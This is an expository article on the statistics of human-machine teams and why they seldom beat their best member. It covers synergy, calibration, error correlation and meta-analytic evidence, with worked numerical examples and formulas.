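# Why human-machine teams often fail to beat their best member

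## What it means for a team to beat its best member

A human-machine team is a person and a computer program that work on the same problem and arrive at one answer. For example, a radiologist reads a scan with help from a program that classifies it, or a forecaster consults a language model before estimating the probability of an election result. Some chess tournaments let players use chess programs during games. People form such teams mostly because they expect each member to have information the other lacks, so that the two do better together than either would alone. A program can draw on millions of patient records, while a doctor who has treated one patient for years knows things about that patient that no record contains.

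In experiments, a human-machine team usually does better than the person would have done alone, but often worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This is strange, because anyone could have matched the better member's score by using that member alone. There are several competing explanations.

### Synergy and augmentation

"The team did better" can mean two things, depending on what it did better than. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gave the two meanings separate names. Augmentation means that the team performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that it performs better than the person alone and also better than the machine alone. In other words, it beats its best member, the one with the higher score when each works without the other. Many papers call synergy "complementarity". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán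 (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

L(team) < min{ L(person), L(machine) },

where L is the loss, a measure of error over a set of cases, such as the share of wrong answers.

When the person is the better member, the tests for augmentation and synergy are the same, because a team that beats the person also beats its best member. When the machine is better, a team can score between the person and the machine, which is augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that produced synergy in one task and only augmentation in another, with the same design and a machine of the same accuracy. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the machine 73%, and people with the machine's help 69%. The machine's help raised people's accuracy by fourteen points, but the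 machine alone was still four points better. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the machine again 73%, and the team 90%, which is synergy.

Augmentation, where the team outperforms the person working alone, is easy to achieve with a good machine. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) points out that a person can improve just by copying a more accurate machine every time, which leaves open why the person is involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation on average but not synergy, where the team outperforms both the person and the machine working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports the same pattern with newer systems.

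Ferrario and colleagues point out two weaknesses of synergy as a measure. First, it is relative, so a team can show synergy and still perform poorly. A person who is right 52% of the time and a machine that is right 54% of the time show synergy if they reach 56% together, which is still too inaccurate for a diagnosis. Second, synergy can be measured only once the correct answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to believe the machine about a current patient. The term "complementarity" can also mislead, because Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, use it for a different comparison, whether a person paired with a machine beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines.

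### Three ways to combine two judgements

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, trace the vast majority of human-machine teams to three basic workflows. In the most common, the machine gives advice and the person decides. A radiologist, for example, sees the program's verdict, perhaps with a confidence figure, and then signs the report she thinks is right. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled worked this way. According to Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, the weak point is that the person decides last and so is solely responsible for telling good advice from bad.

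Alternatively, the person and the machine each give an answer, and a formula combines them. The simplest formula is the average. If the person thinks a river is 400 kilometres long and the machine's estimate is 500, the team's answer is 450, which neither of them gave. On a yes-or-no question, averaging needs probabilities. If the person puts 60% on "yes" and the machine puts 10%, the average is 35%, so the team answers "no". With two members and equal weights, the team always gives the answer of the more confident member, the one whose probability is further from 50%.

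The remaining workflow is routing: a rule decides, case by case, whose answer to use. Online platforms let a program remove material that is obviously prohibited and send the ambiguous posts to human moderators. The ideal rule is easy to write down. Send case x to the person when

P(person is right | x) > P(machine is right | x),

and otherwise keep the machine's answer. Estimating those two probabilities is the hard part, and a branch of machine learning called "learning to defer" trains programs to do it.

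On yes-or-no questions, the three workflows (advice, averaging and routing) are more alike than they seem. When the person and machine agree, the team normally gives their shared answer. Exactly one of them is right when they disagree, and each workflow is a way of choosing between their answers.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a machine and a person judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Working alone, the machine gets 80 right and the person gets 70 right. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, so the person is as accurate on the cases the machine gets wrong as on the others. Then both are right on 56 cases (70% of 80), only the person is right on 14 (70% of 20), only the machine is right on 24, and both are wrong on 6.

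| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The best member, the machine, scores 80. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either member has it, would score 56 + 24 + 14 = 94, missing only the six cases that both members get wrong. A team that tosses a coin whenever its members disagree would get the 56 shared successes and, on average, half of the 38 disagreements, for a score of 75. That is five better than the person and five worse than the machine, so the team shows augmentation even though it cannot tell which member is right.

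These numbers are invented but plausible. Across ten datasets on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes, Berger and colleagues found that the machine was right 77% of the time. The machine was right and the person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%.

To beat the machine's score of 80, the team has to settle at least 25 of its 38 disagreements correctly, about two in three. Starting from 80, the team gains a point each time it takes the person's answer on one of the 14 cases that only the person has right, and loses a point each time it does so on one of the 24 that only the machine has right. A doctor who overrides the machine on 10 of the 14 and on 6 of the 24 brings the team to 84. A doctor who catches the same number of machine errors but overrides it on 12 of the 24 brings the team to 78, which is worse than the machine alone.

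*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general rule. If the machine is the better member and the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, the team beats the machine exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where the person's answer prevails over the machine's. Being right in ten of sixteen such cases is therefore enough, but ten of twenty-two is not.

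Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, have useful names for the two kinds of disagreement. The opportunity is the share of cases in which the person is right and the machine is wrong, here 14%. The risk is the share in which the machine is right and the person is wrong, here 24%. (Psychologists know the opportunity as "broken-leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema and contains nothing about the leg he has just broken.)

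Opportunity and risk together fix how much any selection can gain. Write *a* for the machine's accuracy, *h* for the person's, Ω for the opportunity and R for the risk. The perfect selector is right wherever the machine is right and also on the opportunity. Equally, it is right wherever the person is right and also on the risk. Its accuracy O is therefore

O = a + Ω = h + R.

So it gains Ω over the machine and R over the person. The best member is the one it gains less over, which gives

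O − max{a, h} = min{Ω, R}.

No rule for choosing between two answers can beat the perfect selector, so selection can improve on the best member by at most the smaller of opportunity and risk, which is 14 points in the example. Shi and colleagues measured the same quantities on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in checking AI systems for safety. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, and a perfect selector would have been right on 78.0%.

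The limit applies only when the team selects one of its members' answers. An average of two numerical estimates can be closer to the truth than either estimate. Even on yes-or-no questions, a person can abandon an answer that both members gave. In a study of spinal X-rays that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, the surgeon and the machine were both wrong in 14 judgements, but the surgeon's final decision was right in 10 of them. The surgeons also abandoned a correct shared answer 16 times out of 177. In four of the seven clinical studies in that paper, people almost never corrected a shared error.

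### Error correlation

The table assumed unrelated errors. Real errors tend to go together, if only because a blurred scan is hard for everybody. To measure this, take the share of cases that both members get wrong and subtract the share that chance alone would produce:

C = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(machine wrong).

In the example, C is 0.06 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0. Dividing C by the product of the two standard deviations, √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.80), gives the error correlation. This is an ordinary correlation, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors that coincide entirely.

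If both members are wrong on 12 cases instead of 6, while their separate scores stay at 80 and 70, C becomes 0.06 and the error correlation about 0.33. The opportunity drops from 14 to 8, the risk from 24 to 18, and the perfect selector from 94 to 88. Nobody could detect this change from the two members' scores. Shi and colleagues derive the general rule that, with the two accuracies fixed, the opportunity and the risk each fall by as much as C rises. Correlations from different papers are not always comparable, however. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, estimate a correlation between underlying confidence scores, not between errors.

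### Calibration, and knowing when one is right

To choose between its members on the 38 disagreements, a team needs some sign of who is right, and the obvious sign is confidence. Confidence can be good or bad in two different ways.

A member is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the things it calls 70% likely happen. A member can be calibrated even if it cannot tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a machine gets 80 of 100 answers right and a person gets 70. If the machine says "80% sure" every time and the person says "70% sure" every time, both are perfectly calibrated. A rule that follows the more confident member will then follow the machine on every case and score 80, the same as the machine alone.

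Confidence would help the team if it were higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025) call this metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy*, and forecasters call it discrimination or resolution. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% means that confidence is uninformative, and 100% means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

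Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give an example of sensitivity without calibration, in which someone reports 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Suppose the machine in our example did the same. A partner who took its 99% at face value would never override it, and the team would stay at 80 correct answers. A partner who had learned that 99% signals a wrong answer would take over on exactly the 20 cases the machine gets wrong and answer 14 of them correctly, bringing the team to 94.

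Poor calibration is often easy to repair. With a record of past answers, anyone can work out how often the answers at each stated confidence level were right, and replace the stated level with that rate. Li and Steyvers note that improving sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or its training. Relabelling cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one if both were given the same confidence level.

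Even two calibrated members whose confidence is informative may not know whom to follow. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning the members' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will in some situations do worse than the worst member, unless it practically always follows the same one. The exception is that a rule can always safely follow a calibrated member who is completely certain. A small constructed case, separate from the running example, shows how a rule can do worse than the worst member.

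| Cases | Person | Machine | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% sure | 80% sure, same answer | Both |
| 40 | 60% sure | 60% sure, same answer | Both on 20, neither on 20 |
| 10 | 80% sure | 60% sure, opposite answer | Machine |
| 10 | 60% sure | 80% sure, opposite answer | Person |

Suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 100 cases. Each is 80% sure on 50 cases and right on 40 of them, and 60% sure on the other 50 and right on 30. Both are calibrated, both are right more often when more confident, and each scores 70. But if the more confident member is wrong every time they disagree, a team that follows that member scores only 60. A member can be right on 80% of all the cases where it is 80% sure, yet right less often on those where the other member disagrees. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team needs either independent judgements or data on how the two members' answers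 relate to each other and to the truth.

### Where the gain could go missing

Steyvers and Kumar distinguish teams that never had the potential for synergy from teams that had it and wasted it. Three explanations for the missing gain involve a lack of potential, a failure to use it, or both. The first is that person and machine make the same mistakes, which leaves little opportunity for improvement. The second is that the opportunity exists, but the weaker member cannot tell the 14 cases where it should override the stronger one from the 24 where it should not. The third is that people accept and reject advice at the wrong times, even when they had the means to do better. They give up their own correct answers for the machine's wrong ones (over-reliance) and keep their own wrong answers when the machine is right (under-reliance).

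## What pooled experiments show

The finding that teams beat the person but not their best member comes mainly from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of other researchers' published experiments. They registered their plan in advance and in July 2023 searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment and report the scores of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons of a team with its members.

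Testing for synergy requires scores for the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. This requirement excludes tasks that neither can do alone. It also excludes much of the early research on generative AI, which compared people with and without the machine but never scored the machine by itself.

The experiments used different measures, such as the share of right answers, the error in an estimated house price or a rating of quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into a number called Hedges' g:

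g = J × (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much scores differ between participants, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. To measure synergy, the baseline is the team's best member, and to measure augmentation, it is the person alone. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points below its best member. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

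The pooled g was −0.23 for synergy (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and 0.64 for augmentation (0.53 to 0.74). The synergy result barely changed when the researchers removed outliers, left out each paper in turn or dropped the numbers they had read off graphs. They found no sign that journals had favoured studies that found synergy, but they did find signs of such a bias for augmentation, so the true augmentation effect may be smaller than 0.64.

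### Who is better alone

The result depends heavily on which member is stronger. On average, teams outperformed their best member when the person was better alone (g = 0.46) and underperformed their best member when the machine was better alone (g = −0.54).

| Comparisons | Number | Team against best member | Team against person | Team against machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
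| Machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Published 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| Published 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Published 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Published 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

(Vaccaro and colleagues fitted a separate model for each column, which is why 0.46 and 0.40 differ although both compare the team with the person.)

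On average, teams did slightly better than the machine alone, by 0.30, though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. They fell short only when compared with whichever member was better at the task. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), instead described teams as failing to surpass machines working on their own.

The overall average is negative because the machine was better in two-thirds of the comparisons. Weighting 0.46 and −0.54 by their numbers of comparisons gives −0.21, close to the pooled figure of −0.23. By the same arithmetic, the average would have been about zero if people had been better in 54% of the comparisons. So the pooled figure partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to study.

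Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this split arises because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. But it could arise without any such difference. Take the earlier example of 100 cases, in which the machine scores 80, the person scores 70 and their errors are unrelated. Suppose that when they disagree, the person switches to the machine's answer half the time if the machine is right and a quarter of the time if it is wrong. The team then gets 56 + 12 + 10.5 = 78.5 cases right on average, fewer than the machine alone. If the person scores 80 and the machine 70, with the same switching habits, the team gets 56 + 7 + 18 = 81, more than the person alone. The person is no better at spotting bad advice, but keeping her own answer most of the time leads to fewer errors when she is right more often than the machine.

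Synergy also differed significantly by task type. In decision tasks, where participants choose between options or give a number, g was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a summary, it was 0.19. That estimate rests on only 34 comparisons and has an interval from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks may favour teams because the tasks mix insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in that a machine can take over.

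The other columns of the table suggest a simpler explanation. In creation tasks, teams beat the machine by more than they beat the person, so the person must have been the better member on average. In decision tasks, the machine was better. Teams may therefore have done better in creation tasks just because people were better than the machines at those tasks. The apparent improvement over time could have a similar explanation. Between 2020 and 2022, the team's lead over the person hardly changed, while its lead over the machine rose from −0.21 to 0.82. This would be expected if later experiments used machines that were weaker relative to their participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately, so their analysis cannot confirm or rule out these explanations.

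Several things that researchers had expected to help made no significant difference. Synergy was −0.25 when the machine explained its answers and −0.21 when it did not. It was −0.12 when the machine displayed its confidence and −0.29 when it did not. It was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Only three experiments fixed in advance which member did which part of the work. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

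### Hotel reviews and birds

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the experiment behind the contrast between fake hotel reviews, where the team did worse than the machine, and birds, where it showed synergy. The experiment recruited 225 online workers, 25 for each condition of each task, and each worker judged 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw a machine's answers, and some saw both the answers and warnings about where the machine was weak.

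The machine was a mock-up whose errors the researchers had planned. For every participant, it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items of one difficult kind and 1 of 5 of another. That is 22 of 30, or 73%, but the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. The warnings appeared on the ten difficult items and described the machine's record on items of that kind.

The team scores of 69% for reviews and 90% for birds, against 55% and 81% for unaided people, seem to come from the participants who saw the warnings. The confidence intervals for that group's gain over unaided people centre on 14 points for reviews and 8 points for birds, which fits those scores. People who saw only the machine's answers did not do significantly better than unaided people in either task. The best-known example of synergy in this literature therefore comes from people who had been warned where the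 machine was likely to fail.

The warnings worked differently in the two tasks. Unaided participants could tell red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. Participants who saw only the machine's answers did significantly worse on these birds, and adding the warnings restored accuracy. With hotel reviews, the gain came mostly from the ordinary reviews, where people followed the machine more readily once they knew where it tended to fail. The warnings did not significantly raise accuracy on the difficult reviews.

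Participants could have scored higher by reversing the machine's answers on the difficult reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the machine is right on only 20% of such reviews, the opposite answer is right on 80%. A participant who reversed the machine on all the difficult reviews and followed it on the ordinary ones would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without any skill at spotting fake reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants did not know whether to override the machine even when they knew it was probably wrong.

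In a third task, classifying satellite images, unaided people were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the machine. The machine's help did not significantly improve their accuracy, with or without warnings. So a team may show no synergy even when the person is its better member. The bird result is also less certain than it looks, because the gain over unaided people only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

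### How much weight the average can bear

Results vary so widely between experiments that the average effect is a poor guide to how any particular team will do. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 97.7%, which means that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1 (variance 1.19), nearly five times the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are above zero. The raw results are similar in decision tasks scored by accuracy, where the team beat its best member in 140 of 315 comparisons.

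The choice of baseline also biases the result downwards, because measured scores include some luck. If a person and a machine are equally good, the higher of their two scores will on average be a little above their true ability, so a team that is exactly as good will seem to fall short. None of the four referees whose reports appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* raised this problem.

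The bias is probably small. If the machine's score is fixed and *n* people work alone, the bias is at most about 0.4/√*n* in units of g, or 0.08 for a group of 25. It reaches that size only when the two members are equally good, and almost disappears once they are two standard errors apart. Even if every experiment had equally good members and groups of 25, correcting for the bias would move the pooled figure only from −0.23 to −0.15. It also does not explain the −0.54 for tasks where the machine was better, because the baseline there is the machine's score, which is unaffected by chance differences among participants. Chance can inflate the machine's score if the test is short, and some experiments used as few as 15 images. But the team usually worked on the same images, so its score would have included some of the same inflation.

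A more serious limitation is that people made the final decision in nearly all the systems, so the pooled result is mostly about taking advice and tells us little about averaging or routing. It may also be too pessimistic about advice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers for what chance participants had to learn. In the typical experiment, participants did about 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice, and were never told whether they had been right. All 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online studies, as they note in their supplement, and in 236 of them participants saw the machine's output while they were still making up their minds.

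In ten of the papers, participants learned the right answers as they went along. Synergy averaged 0.12 in those papers and −0.17 in the others, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the machine also explained its answers, synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, a larger gap. This makes sense, because people can learn from an explanation when to distrust the machine only if they find out afterwards whether the machine was right.

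The evidence on feedback is thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons in four papers, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the papers with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues point out that feedback helps only if it is accurate and prompt. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

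The pooled experiments also predate today's language models. The first version of Vaccaro and colleagues' manuscript included tests in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model, and the pairs worked more efficiently than either member alone. One referee thought GPT-4 had probably already removed this advantage, and the researchers cut the tests on another referee's advice. If team results still depend in the same way on which member is better alone, stronger machines should make synergy rarer, because the machine will be the better member on more tasks.

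*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and more favorable result. In a word-guessing task with generative AI, mixed groups did better than groups made up only of people or only of machines. However, this comparison does not show whether a mixed group beats its best single member.

### Is synergy the right test?

One of the referees objected to judging teams by average performance. The referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare but very harmful errors, which barely affect an average. Suppose a machine makes two errors in 100 cases, one causing 100 units of harm and the other 1, while a team makes five errors causing 1 unit each. The machine is more accurate, at 98% against 95%, but its errors cause 101 units of harm and the team's cause 5. This is a good reason to measure harm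 as well as accuracy, but researchers can still compare the team with its best member on either measure.

Ferrario and colleagues make a more basic objection. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives right answers. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis from a doctor and a program needs to know whether the process behind it is reliable. A record of synergy is evidence of reliability, as are proper validation, training and monitoring, but synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a machine never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, yet a doctor who always defers to it is perfectly reliable. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that synergy should not be the goal in itself and advise regulators not to require it.

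Other researchers do treat complementarity as the goal. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) describe the key challenge as structuring collaboration to achieve it. Vaccaro and colleagues argue on practical grounds that people who combine a person and a machine usually expect the pair to do better than either alone, because otherwise they could "just use the best of the two".

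The two sides are largely answering different questions. The patient wants to know whether to believe a diagnosis, and a team's diagnosis can deserve belief even if the team shows no synergy. The hospital has to decide whether to have a team at all. If it cares only about accuracy, the perfect machine is not a counterexample, because a doctor who always defers to it adds nothing and it is correct to find no synergy.

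The advice to use the best member alone assumes that the hospital knows which member that is. Researchers can tell from the scores after an experiment, but someone choosing in advance may guess wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared teams with their weaker member and found that the teams were ahead by 1.14. The teams were behind their best member by 0.23, so on these averages, a user who picks the better member less than about 83% of the time would do better with the team.

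## First explanation: the two make the same mistakes

If a radiologist and a program overlook the same tumours, a team that chooses between their answers will miss them too. How much shared errors reduce the possible gain depends on whether the team averages numbers or chooses between answers.

### Averaging two estimates

Take a person and a machine who both estimate a quantity, such as next year's sales. Both are unbiased, which means that their errors average zero over many cases. The better member's errors have standard deviation σ₁, the weaker member's have the larger standard deviation σ₂, and the correlation between them is ρ. If the team gives the weaker estimate a weight of *v* and the better one the remaining 1 − *v*, the variance of the team's error (its average squared error) is

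V = (1 − v)²σ₁² + v²σ₂² + 2v(1 − v)ρσ₁σ₂.

At *v* = 0 the team simply uses its better member. The slope of V at that point is −2σ₁(σ₁ − ρσ₂), so a little weight on the weaker estimate reduces the error as long as ρ is below σ₁/σ₂. Setting the slope to zero gives the best weight for the weaker estimate,

v* = σ₁(σ₁ − ρσ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and putting that weight back into V gives the lowest variance the team can reach,

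V* = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

When the correlation between the two members' errors equals the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, the best weight for the weaker estimate is zero. For errors of 1 and 1.5, this happens at a correlation of 0.67, and the best combination is then the better member's estimate alone, which has a variance of 1.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the weaker estimate | Variance with the best weight | Variance of a plain average |
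|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the best weighting has 13% less variance than the better member alone, so the typical error is only about 7% smaller. A plain average is worse than the better member alone whenever the correlation is above 0.25.

When the correlation is above 0.67, the formula gives the weaker estimate a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, the weaker member tends to err in the same direction as the better member, but by 1.35 times as much. If the weaker estimate is the higher of the two, the better one is probably too high, and the team should choose a number lower than both. In principle this brings the variance back below 1, but the team would need to know the correlation very precisely.

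The weights go back to *The Combination of Forecasts*, which Bates and Granger first published in 1969. They combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and found that the combination could have a lower mean-square error than either set. In practice, a team has to estimate the variances and the correlation from past errors, and its estimates may be poor. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones. A team with unequal members needs unequal weights to beat its better member, but it may not have enough data to get the weights right.

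### Choosing between two answers

If both members get a yes-or-no question wrong, they have given the same answer, so nothing alerts the team to the error. The table again uses the 100 cases in which the machine alone scores 80 and the person alone scores 70, and varies only the correlation between their errors.

| Error correlation | Only the person right | Only the machine right | Perfect selector | Disagreements the team must settle correctly to match the machine |
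|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 24 | 94 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 90.3 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 86.7 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 13 | 83 | 81% |
| 0.76 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100% |

As the correlation between their errors rises, the remaining disagreements become harder to settle. The cases where only the person is right and the cases where only the machine is right fall by the same number, and there were fewer of the first kind to begin with. The person is right in 37% of disagreements when the errors are unrelated, but in 19% when the correlation is 0.6, so someone who overrides the machine then needs much stronger grounds.

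At 0.76 the person makes all 20 of the machine's errors and ten more besides. The correlation can go no higher with these two accuracies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for the highest possible correlation, which simplifies to

ρ_max = √[ p(1 − q) / q(1 − p) ],

where *p* is the better member's error rate and *q* the weaker member's. For two equally accurate members it is 1. So, as with numerical estimates, the correlation at which the gain disappears depends on how unequal the members are.

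On yes-or-no questions, though, shared errors alone cannot push a team below its best member. A team that tosses a coin at every disagreement scores 75 in every row of the table, because each extra case that both get wrong comes with an extra case that both get right. A team that always follows the machine scores 80 in every row. Shared errors can therefore explain why the teams in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis had little to gain, but not why teams with a stronger machine did worse than that machine.

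### How many opinions a group is worth

The same arithmetic applies to larger groups. If *J* forecasters are equally good and every two of them have the same error correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J. The average of *n* forecasters with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives this equivalence and calls the upper bounds on such groups "remarkably low". As the group grows, the equivalent number of independent forecasters, *n*, approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, no group is more informative than 3.3 independent forecasters, and at 0.5 a thousand forecasters are slightly less informative than two independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) concludes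 that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

Human experts' opinions are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 from medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 from economic modelling. When thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Such figures can overstate the problem, because experts' opinions also correlate when they are all close to the truth, and only the correlation between their errors limits what a group can gain.

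Broomell and Budescu also modeled where the correlation comes from. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of cues, such as medical test results, and adds random error. Experts agree more when they weight the cues alike, as people with the same training tend to do. But the largest influence is how strongly the cues are correlated with each other. Two doctors who look at entirely different tests will still have correlated opinions if the tests are correlated. Random error lowers the correlation, so a low correlation can come from pure noise, as with a coin flip, and isn't valuable in itself.

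Armstrong's review *Combining Forecasts* recommends making forecasts more independent by using different data or different methods. When a person and a machine look at the same scan, they have the same data, so any independence has to come mostly from their methods.

### People and image classifiers

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the difference in method is enough. They took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object and animal, such as ovens, boats and bears, and distorted each one at four strengths to make 4,800 images. 145 people classified 200 images each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images. The researchers had retrained the networks to different degrees on distorted images, so that some were worse than people and some better.

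A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. The researchers fitted it to each member's answers and confidence on some of the images and tested it on the rest. On the least distorted images, the correlation between members' underlying confidence scores was about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 for a person and a network. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, two equally good members are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones at a correlation of 0.7 and 1.43 at 0.4.

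The mixed pairs were generally more accurate than the pairs of people or the pairs of networks. But a second person was sometimes a better partner than AlexNet, a network that was much less accurate than people. Across 320 comparisons with different networks, distortions and amounts of retraining, mixed pairs were more accurate only within a narrow band where the person and the network had similar accuracy. The researchers calculated that this band would be wider, but still limited, if people's and networks' scores were unrelated.

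The low correlation was useful partly because the model used more than the members' answers. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the answers, and 74.8% of the time when it also used both members' confidence and corrected for the objects each member tended to confuse.

The equations in the paper also show when a mixed pair beats its best single member. Let *s* be the stronger member's signal strength, meaning how far its scores for the right answer stand out from the noise, and *w* the weaker member's. Some rearranging gives

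(strength of the ideal mixed pair)² = s² + (w − ρs)² / (1 − ρ²).

The last term is never negative, so an ideal combination never does worse than its best member. It does better at every correlation except ρ = w/s, the same ratio rule as for numerical estimates. But building an ideal combination requires knowing both strengths and the correlation.

### A proposed threshold

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that there is a sharp limit. Above a certain error correlation, they write, no rule for combining two members' answers and confidence can beat the best member. For yes-or-no questions they give the threshold as

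ρ* ≈ e*(a₋ − a* + a*a₋) / (e_H e_M),

where a* and a₋ are the higher and lower accuracies, e_H and e_M are the two error rates, and e* is the smaller of them.

When both members have the same accuracy, a, the formula reduces to a²/(1 − a), which rises with accuracy and passes 1 at about 62%. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula rules nothing out for equally accurate pairs above that level. If each member is right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2. For the 100 cases above, it gives 1.53, but the correlation there cannot exceed 0.76, and at 0.76 a team that chooses between the two answers can gain nothing.

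The paper's plain-English explanation doesn't match its formula. In the formula, the threshold for error correlation rises with the members' accuracy. The explanation puts the threshold at 0.8 for two 80%-accurate members, but adds that near-perfect members "require near-zero error correlation", so the threshold falls towards zero. According to a footnote, the formula applies only to members who are barely better than chance, and the threshold for more accurate members also depends on how informative their confidence is.

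A more basic problem with the claim of impossibility is that it fails in the paper's own model. Like Steyvers and colleagues, Guo and colleagues assume that each member receives evidence with normally distributed noise and is more confident when the evidence is stronger. If the members are equally good, the equation for the ideal pair gives a gain at every correlation below 1. For example, if two members are each 80% accurate, an error correlation of about 0.83 is above the supposed limit, but a team that follows the more confident member will still be right about 80.2% of the time.

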